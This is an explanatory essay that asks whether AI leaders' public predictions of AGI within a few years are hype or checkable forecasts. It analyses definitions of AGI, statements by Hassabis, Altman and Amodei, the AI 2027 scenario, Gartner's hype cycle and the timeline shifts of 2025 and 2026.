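# Public claims about AGI: hype cycle or forecast of transformative change within three to five years

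## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, in contrast to a program that does a single thing well, such as playing chess. Several leaders of AI companies say that it is only a few years away. One of them is Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, who in October 2026 said that he expected AGI within two to three years. "It's soon," he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, whose profile of him also ran as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Critics hear such statements differently. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards AGI as little more than "a very good marketing slogan", as she put it in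 Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

Hassabis gave a date for AGI, but Gopnik holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. In her example, young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, AGI as Hassabis describes it cannot happen, though machines might still do a large part of the world's office work by 2029. If she is wrong, companies may still use the term to sell things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, transcribes a January 2026 interview at Davos in which Hassabis himself said that AGI should not become a marketing term and that it has always had a scientific definition. Others in the field define AGI so differently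 that who is right depends on the definition.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with humans at paid work, but the charter doesn't specify which tasks count or how much "most" is. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) cite it as one of several definitions that they think mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people who use them.

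Hassabis sets a different and in some respects much higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. At Davos he said these include founding a new genre of art, controlling a body as an athlete does, and proposing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, whereas today's systems solve problems that someone else has posed. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is whether an AI system with only the knowledge available up to 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

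Surveys of AI researchers use yet another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its wording varies. In a review of AGI forecasting for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give two versions. In one, machines outperform humans at every task. In the other, they can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (Language models wrote most of the prose of this review, as RAND discloses, and its staff checked the facts and references.)

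Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outperforms professionals at programming, accounting, contract drafting and nearly everything else people do at a screen, but that cannot fix a pipe and has never produced an original scientific idea. If screen work makes up most of the economy's valuable work, this system is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It is not AGI by Hassabis's definition, and it is not HLMI in the every-task wording. A machine that did most jobs, including manual ones, about as well as an average worker, but none of them better, would be HLMI in the professions wording. It would not be AGI under the charter, which requires a system to outperform people.

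Something close to this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified, according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. Astra had almost saturated the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle test in one of two set-ups, but the foundation replied that saturating the test does not prove AGI.

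Some people set the bar lower still. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the arrival of language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses his argument to separate generality from level of ability, two properties that the word now tends to merge. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A group of researchers likewise argued in a *Nature* commentary that current models have enough breadth and depth to count as AGI. Salvaggio (2026) quotes and disputes the commentary in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answered that calling current models AGI changes the meaning of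 the term, which originally required robust competence in unfamiliar situations. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but his working definition, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, is an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. With a bar that low, "AGI within three years" is already true, so the forecast is of no use to an investor or a minister.

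Forecast dates also differ by decades depending on the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of the related target "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Even with the definition fixed, the framing of the question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain the whole dispute, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

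### Capability, deployment and transformation

A second confusion is about what AGI is supposed to do once it exists. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the capability stage, a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it. In the deployment stage, firms and people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. The transformation stage begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

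Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be correct. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same distinction to challenge the idea of AGI as a milestone. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear threshold and that meaningful effects will depend on long-term diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work. One could accept their argument and still agree with Hassabis's date, since he defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how many people use it.

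"Transformative" also has several meanings. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reserved the term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers have often translated this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that other writers apply the term to the reorganisation of industries that AI is already causing. Karnofsky's stricter definition matters more for the claims of AI leaders, because few people doubt that AI is a useful new product. Sarma and colleagues set a much lower threshold for the onset of transformation, since they would accept a statistically detectable rise in productivity, which is a far smaller change than an industrial revolution.

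### Why hype and forecast are not opposites

"Hype" is no better defined than AGI. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and found no shared meaning. Some people use the word for intense enthusiasm, some for a collective state of anticipation, and some for any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. Only the last of these lets anyone test a particular statement. Made a little more exact, it reads as follows: hype is a public claim that the speaker states more strongly than the evidence available to the speaker warrants, whatever later happens. (A "hype cycle" is something else, a supposed pattern in which expectations of a technology rise, collapse and settle, best known from a curve that the consultancy Gartner draws.)

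A forecast is a statement about the future with a defined event, a date, and a stated or implied probability. Checking one also requires a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

A claim can be both hype and a forecast, because whether it is hype depends on how well the evidence supports it, and whether it is a forecast depends on its form. An executive who announces a 95% chance of AGI by a named day, under a precise criterion but with thin evidence, is making a forecast and also engaging in hype. "AI will change everything", said with the same confidence and no date, is hype but not a forecast. Whether a claim comes true is a separate question, since a poorly supported claim can still turn out to be true.

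| | The claim came true | The claim did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted when said | Two large trials in patients succeed. The company says that a third will probably succeed, and it does. | Two large trials in patients succeed. The company says that a third will probably succeed, and it fails. |
| Not warranted when said | The company has tested the drug only in mice. It says that the drug will certainly work in patients, and it does. | The company has tested the drug only in mice. It says that the drug will certainly work in patients, and it does not. |

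The two claims in the bottom row are hype and the two in the top row are not, even though each row has one claim that came true and one that failed.

Real cases are harder to place. After DeepMind's early systems had learned to play Atari games, Hassabis told his staff that one day they would win a Nobel Prize with this technology, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared one for predicting the structures of proteins. The remark therefore belongs in the left-hand column, but its row depends on what Hassabis had reason to believe when all he could show was a program that played Breakout well. He also named no date, so the remark could never have been proved wrong.

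Probabilities complicate the outcome column further. A forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 20% chance thinks it will probably not arrive by then. If 2030 begins without it, the outcome she considered more likely has occurred, so this does not make her forecast hype. The forecast would have been hype if the evidence in 2026 had supported only 1%, even if AGI did arrive. A single outcome is weak evidence about such a forecast. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about one in five happens. Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasting does not yet have the resolved forecasts needed for this check.

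### Four questions in place of one

"Hype or forecast?" therefore has no single answer. It breaks up into four questions that evidence can bear on:

1. Are the statements specific enough to check?
2. Are they sincere?
3. Did the evidence available to the speakers warrant them?
4. Will they prove true?

The same speaker can make both specific and vague claims within a few months. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis told an audience in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", which no observation could refute. His claim of "AGI within two to three years" is far more specific, since it gives a date and he has said what he means by AGI. It still lacks a probability, and nobody has agreed on who would judge whether a new theory of physics was good enough.

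The charge that the companies' claims are marketing is mostly about sincerity. Barfield (2025) wrote in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers see the claims as marketing spin. But neither a motive to exaggerate nor words chosen for effect show that a speaker disbelieves what he says. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He could have had that aim and still believed everything he said.

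Sincerity also doesn't show that a claim is warranted, because people often believe things on poor evidence. Warrant is especially hard to judge here because the head of a laboratory sees unreleased models and internal results that outsiders do not. Outsiders can say whether the public evidence supports a claim, but they can only guess about the unreleased evidence. Truth matters most to anyone who has to plan for the outcome, and a claim can turn out to be true even if it fails on all the other counts.

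The last question needs calendar dates. "Three to five years" is counted from the date of the statement, so for a claim made in December 2026 the window runs from the end of 2029 to the end of 2031. Hassabis's latest estimate is earlier, between October 2028 and October 2029. Earlier in 2026 he was still saying three to five years, and an estimate that changes this much is of little use without its date. The window applies to each target separately. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2029 but the economy doesn't change on the scale of the industrial revolution until 2040, the claim about capability was right and the claim about transformative change within five years was wrong.

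Until those dates arrive, people can only weigh partial evidence, which requires hypotheses that exclude each other. A claim can be both hype and true, as the drug company example shows, so the hypotheses should instead be "AGI will exist by the end of 2031" and "it will not". A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If an observation is four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, someone who started at even odds should move to four to one in favour of AGI by the end of 2031. An observation that is equally probable under both should not change the odds, however much attention it gets.

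## What company leaders have said, and which statements can be checked

A forecast can be checked only if it includes an event, a date, a probability and a criterion for deciding whether the event happened. Leaders of AI companies seldom give all four, and what they leave out varies from one statement to the next.

Some statements don't predict an event that can be checked later. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a January blog post, *Reflections*, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," adding that he meant AGI as OpenAI had traditionally understood it. This is a claim about what the company knew in 2025. If there is still no AGI in 2035, Altman could reply that OpenAI knew how to build it but could not get enough chips. OpenAI also has no single traditional understanding of AGI. Time set his sentence beside the definition in the company's charter, which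 is about economically valuable work, while VentureBeat (2025) quoted another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans this means and what the systems would be smarter at. Altman has since called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

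OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 concern the present, which should make them easier to check than forecasts. But Greg Brockman told reporters that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which claims only that the feeling is reasonable. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". Whether that is true depends on the definition of AGI, and his earlier standard was a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disagreed and made a more testable claim, telling Information Age that he would eat his hat if people did not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One good example would prove him right, but he and OpenAI would first have to agree on what counts as trivial.

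In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent the White House its advice on AI policy. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This gives an earliest date but no latest one, so no delay could contradict it. On the first page of the same document, however, the company wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". That claim is much bolder, and more useful to a reader because it will be false if powerful AI has not been built by the time the administration's term ends in January 2029.

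Leaders most often omit the resolution criterion, and even when they give one, it may not stay fixed. In Exame's version of Hassabis's Einstein test, the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it must make the discoveries of 1905. In The Free Press Journal's (2026) version, the cut-off is 1911 and the system must produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system might pass one version and fail the other. Without a criterion, speakers end up judging their own success. Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Sixteen years later, he said the plan's "broad arcs" had gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell, 2026).

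The table applies the test to ten statements. Two come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

| Speaker and date | Words | Target | Window | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI as OpenAI traditionally understood it | None | Future event, date, probability, criterion |
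| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents" | Agents that "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | Probability, criterion |
| Amodei, January 2025, as quoted in The Free Press Journal | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | The same | January 2027 to January 2028 | Probability, criterion |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI | By January 2029 | Criterion, and a probability unless "will" means 100% |
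| Anthropic, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | From late 2026, with no end | Latest date, probability, criterion |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "On the ten-year timeline I'm at 90%" | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | By February 2036 | Criterion |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "more like a 50/50 thing" | The same | One to two, "maybe" one to three years | Single end date, criterion |
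| Brockman, September 2026, in Information Age | "we are now in the AGI era" | An "AGI era" | Present | Definite event, criterion |
| Huang, September 2026, in Information Age | "AGI has arrived" | AGI | Present | Criterion |
| Hassabis, October 2026, in Tom's Guide | "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | A system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | Probability, agreed criterion |

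Amodei's 90% comes closest to a complete forecast, but nobody will be able to mark it wrong until 2036.

### Amodei's numbers

Amodei summarizes what he calls powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies of it run at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. An outsider could count the copies and measure their speed, but whether the model can write "extremely good novels", which he also lists, is a matter of taste.

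Amodei gives no rule for judging a system that meets only part of the description, though he thinks such a result is one of two ways he could be wrong. The other is a shock, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If AI systems program superbly but make no such discoveries, both Amodei and his critics will be able to claim they were right.

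Asked about the present, Amodei said that if the country of geniuses existed "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. That test works only if the success is unmistakable, so it can't identify a partial one. Patel suggested a smaller test from his own business. His video editors improve over their first six months as they learn his tastes and those of his audience, and he asked when an AI system would do the same. Amodei gave the same one to three years. Patel can check this prediction without a theory of intelligence by comparing an AI system with an editor after six months' work, though it covers only one job.

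Amodei put the chance at about 50% within one to three years and at 90% within ten. These figures imply only that the chance within five years is between about 50% and 90%. He gave no figure for the three-to-five-year window, but said he had "very high conviction" that it would come within "a few years".

Given his figures, he also need not change his mind much if February 2029 passes without a country of geniuses. Of the 50 percentage points of probability that would remain, 40 fall in the following seven years, so he should then put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 40/50, or 80%. Later in the interview he raised his ten-year figure to "99%, 95%", which would make that chance 90% or higher. He would be less confident than this only if the miss also persuaded him that his way of forecasting was wrong.

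A prediction can give an exact number and still leave listeners guessing which event it describes. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He says that he did not specify whose code, and that it happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He complains that many people took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He places several other events between these two, such as AI writing all of the code, or doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos.

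### Hassabis's moving date

Checking Hassabis's statement "I'm updating nearer and nearer" requires knowing his earlier estimates. The Free Press Journal calls the exact trajectory disputed because outlets cite different earlier figures. The AI Corner, a newsletter, cites another range from a Semafor interview in *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI, recalls that in early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. The estimates are easier to compare as calendar dates.

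| When he spoke | Estimate as reported | Calendar window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| Earlier in 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | The Free Press Journal |
| May 2026 | Four years or even sooner | By May 2030 | Axios |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Tom's Guide |

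His October 2026 estimate put AGI at least two years closer than his December 2025 estimate did. But the October window lies wholly inside the one he gave in early 2025, so his estimate has not moved since then. Someone could therefore start from December to argue that insiders are growing more confident, or pick other rows to argue that AGI is always three years away.

Hassabis may have changed his mind twice, but he may also have changed it less than the table suggests, because a range without a probability can describe different parts of the same belief. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance within three years, 50% within five and 80% within ten. She could say "three to five years" when asked how soon it might come and "five to ten" when asked when to expect it, without changing her forecast. A probability for each range would show whether her view had changed.

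### Turning a vague statement into a question

Altman's sentence about knowing how to build AGI can serve as a test of how much work a resolvable question takes. Under the charter's definition it might become:

> By 31 December 2029, will OpenAI have an AI system that does better work than experienced professionals on more than half of 1,000 paid tasks, as judged by a panel that does not know who did the work?

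Nearly everything in this question is new. The question is now whether a system exists, while Altman spoke of knowing how to build one. "Most" has become more than half, and "humans" has become experienced professionals, a higher bar than the average adult. The question still needs detailed rules. Someone has to draw the tasks at random from official job statistics, giving more weight to better-paid work, and someone has to appoint the panel before the test. The system must get the same instructions as the professionals and no human help afterwards, because the charter specifies a highly autonomous system. If OpenAI submits nothing by the deadline, the answer is no. Once these rules are set, Altman would have to add a probability.

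Some of these choices could decide the answer. The charter does not exclude manual work. If 40% of the sampled tasks need hands, a system with no robot body fails all of them and must win more than five out of six of the remaining desk tasks to pass. If the question covered only work at a screen, winning just over half of those tasks would be enough. Two people could therefore agree about what OpenAI's models will be able to do in 2029 and still give opposite answers.

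Altman never named 2029, so a "no" at the end of that year would not show that his 2025 statement was false. Rewriting a statement this way creates a new claim, and Altman would be committed to it only if he accepted its terms.

### How hedges get lost

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that very capable systems could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* kept this hedge. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House still used "could" and "as soon as". Anthropic itself, rather than a journalist, turned the possibility into an expectation and added an end date when it summarised the submission on its website: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic credited the essay with this view.

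Patel repeated the stronger version in the February 2026 interview, telling Amodei that Anthropic "has predicted" such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei called the date a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. He recalled his essay as saying 2026, maybe 2027, and did not mention its caveat that such systems could take "much longer".

When a forecast is given as a number of years from now, the predicted date can move later without anyone noticing, because the wording stays the same. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", repeating an estimate from *Machines of Loving Grace*, published fifteen months earlier. That now meant 2027 at the earliest, whereas the first essay had given 2026.

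Press reports of Amodei's January 2026 essay varied in accuracy. Amodei wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few, but that it could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported that such systems "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years, and Semafor wrote that they "could be two years away". Both kept the uncertainty about the date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei had a "strong belief that within a year or two" people would face a country of geniuses, but he had expressed that much confidence only about "the next few" years.

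Amodei's wording made this mistake easier than it had to be. Near the start of the essay he warned that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". A few pages later he wrote that, if the exponential trend continued, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than humans at essentially everything. He noted that the trend might not continue, but a reader is more likely to remember "cannot possibly" than the condition before it. In a footnote he separated capability from transformation, adding that the social effects might take a few years longer than the technology. A short news item is unlikely to include that distinction.

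Press coverage changed Altman's post the most. He gave no date for AGI, but in the next sentence he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two and reported AGI for 2025. The headline also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman had written that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. The original post was easy to check online, and other reporters read it correctly. VentureBeat noted that it gave no timeline for AGI, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* (2025) said that AGI would not necessarily come that year.

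By then, others had begun to use the undated claim as evidence for their own claims. TechRadar reported that Alan Thompson, who runs a website called the Conservative Countdown to AGI, had moved his counter to 88%, partly because of Altman's comments. Two weeks after the post, Fortune (2025) described rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. Some fans had inferred this from teasers by OpenAI employees, and Altman asked them to lower their expectations "100x". Company leaders and their staff can thus encourage exaggerated claims that the leaders later have to deny.

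At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together in a session called "The Day After AGI", a title that leaves out any doubt about whether AGI will arrive. In a podcast, the World Economic Forum presented the session as a conversation about what happens when AI becomes "smarter than humans at just about everything". This third definition of AGI comes from the Forum.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In the story, a fictional AI company builds a superhuman coder early in 2027. This system programs as well as the company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. Later that year AI systems take over all AI research, and each generation then builds a better successor, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

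The story was a scenario, a description of one way events might unfold. Its authors actually expected a superhuman coder in the second half of 2028, about a year and a half after the date in the story, according to 80,000 Hours. A forecaster can set a story in the year she considers most likely for an event and still think the event will probably come later. For example, she might give it a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 25% during 2027 and 20% during 2028, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years and "never". The single most likely year is then 2027, but the probabilities add up to 50% only in the autumn of 2028. That is her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

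The scenario's title gives only a year, with none of this context. It drew enormous attention, partly through a widely watched video by 80,000 Hours, which now says that the excitement "ran a touch ahead of what people actually believed". People who took the story for a prediction thought its authors expected a superhuman coder in 2027, which the authors considered less likely than not.

The authors then revised their forecast. Their first model had not accounted for improvements to AI becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Some of AI's help to researchers therefore only keeps progress at its old speed. Including this moved their estimate back by one to two years, to between late 2029 and late 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. To anyone who had read the story as a forecast, this looked like a delay of two and a half to three and a half years, but a year and a half of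 that was the original gap between the story and what its authors believed.

The remaining one to two years reflect a real change of mind, and a large one for forecasters who had expected a superhuman coder within about three and a half years. Critics can fairly call it a retreat if they measure it from 2028. Putting the median forecast next to the title, where readers would have seen it before the story, could have prevented some of the criticism.

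## What a hype cycle is, and whether AI is following one

Excitement about *AI 2027* exceeded what the facts supported and then faded, much as in a hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the curve that gave this pattern its name in 1995. She made the chart for a one-off research report, but colleagues and clients liked it, and Gartner began publishing it annually. Gartner presents it as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. A company that can tolerate some failed investments may adopt early, while a more cautious one will want to compare costs and benefits first.

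### Gartner's curve and the tests of it

The horizontal axis of the chart is time. The vertical axis, which Gartner first labelled "visibility" and later "expectations", has no unit. The right-hand column below applies the five phases to AI.

| Phase | What happens | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product | The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, although people could use it at once |
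| Peak of inflated expectations | The press reports successes, many other attempts fail, and some companies act | Firms buy AI tools for fear of falling behind |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials disappoint, weak suppliers fail, and investors back only those who improve their products | Firms cancel projects, AI companies close, and spending on data centres drops |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products arrive, and more firms pay for trials | Firms learn which jobs AI does reliably |
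| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off | AI becomes ordinary business equipment |

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the hype cycle's shape to two theories, one in which expectations rise sharply and then fall, and one in which performance follows an S-curve. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, performance improves little while the technology is poorly understood, then rapidly, and levels out at the technology's limits. People who disagree about AGI disagree mostly about how high those limits are, which the hype cycle does not predict. A trough in 2027 would fit the hype cycle whether it was followed by AGI in 2031 or by decades of useful office software.

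Gartner has placed different kinds of AI at different points on the curve at the same time. In 2023 it put generative AI, which produces text, images and code, at the peak, and AGI on the opening rise, more than ten years from the plateau. In 2025 it had generative AI in the trough and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, at the peak. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold that year, according to 80,000 Hours, so sales of a technology can evidently grow while analysts' expectations of it fall.

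Stringham (2026), who advises companies on AI, defends this way of using the curve in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*. He thinks it is a mistake to place AI at a single point on the curve, since it powers many tools at different stages. That is sensible advice for someone buying software, but it also makes the curve very hard to refute, because an analyst who can divide AI into any number of tools can find one for every phase.

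Researchers who tested the curve mostly found that technologies don't follow it. Steinert and Leifer tracked how energy and utility technologies moved from year to year on Gartner's charts between 2003 and 2009. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searched Gartner's records for complete cycles and found inconsistencies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the pattern of hype varied a great deal between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts since 2000 and found that few technologies had followed an identifiable cycle, and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies early in their adoption.

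The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide use. Many others spread without these swings. Of those that fall into the trough of despondency, six in ten never come out. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half fall into a trough, because the fifth that recover make up four in ten of those that fall. Judged by these past cases, AI would have a 40% chance of recovering from a trough. That figure is not a reliable guide for an industry with AI's revenue, because the past cases probably include many technologies that never found customers.

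Even a perfect match to the curve would be weak evidence about AI itself. *Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) shows that people's reactions to each other can produce the whole curve, including the recovery, whether or not the technology matures. Fenn's idea that expectations often overshoot still holds, but only a minority of technologies go through all five phases.

### Promises too vague to disappoint

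Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI does not follow the hype cycle. Ordinary hype forms around a product or breakthrough and soon fades. "Deep hype" is long-term overpromising that places the transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. People therefore never become disappointed enough to lose their excitement, and money and attention keep coming. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI with nuclear fusion and quantum computing, which in this view also remain always just out of reach.

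Claims about AGI are vague partly because nobody has settled what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come or how it would make a profit. Speakers also disagree about its consequences for government, work, war, ethics and human survival. Altman, for instance, has written that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically, but he has also said that AGI can arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Almost any economic outcome in 2035 would be consistent with one of those remarks.

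The theory describes such statements well. It works less well for others that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, which have time limits. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a loose limit that falls in March 2030 if a few thousand means 2,000 and in the middle of 2038 if it means 5,000.

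Several more recent claims run out sooner. Amodei's January 2025 prediction expires in January 2028, Anthropic's promise of powerful AI under the current administration expires a year later, and Hassabis's latest window closes in October 2029. These are not promises about an undefined future. (A miss would not refute Legg, who thought AGI by 2028 only as likely as not.)

A defender of the deep hype theory could reply that the speakers will name new dates. Belsunces Gonçalves does say that AGI's promoters present it as both imminent and distant, but then short and long timelines both count as support, and the theory excludes very little. It becomes testable if it predicts what happens after a missed date. Suppose January 2029 passes without powerful AI, and Anthropic then names 2032 with the same confidence and raises money just as easily. That would fit deep hype well. If investors and governments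 lose interest instead, the hype cycle's trough will have come after all.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Expert opinion has already changed direction more often than it would in a single hype cycle. In late 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI presented its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Enthusiasts hoped that skill in mathematics and programming would carry over to messier work, and AGI timelines shortened across the field.

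According to 80,000 Hours, that hope faded over 2025. The models became much better at mathematics and code, but they couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, and that gain was hard to repeat. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it to ten or a hundred minutes on every ordinary question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year.

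80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of these longer timelines on 29 January 2026, then added an update in February because opinion had shifted again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released major new models on the same day, both notably better at programming and at working alone through long tasks. Some of the reasons for pessimism had also weakened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so thinking time that is too expensive now may soon be affordable.

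In November 2026 timelines shortened again. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast five months earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The group cited new measurements of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, returning to the year in its title after forecasting later dates.

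AI itself did not get worse in late 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, the best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 and the other models of 2025 were in line with that faster trend. 80,000 Hours concludes that the mood probably became too pessimistic, and was probably becoming too optimistic as it recovered.

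The swings can still be rational. A forecaster should revise her estimate when she learns something surprising, and move it back if the next surprise points the other way. But sound forecasts can move only so much on average. If a sound forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known.

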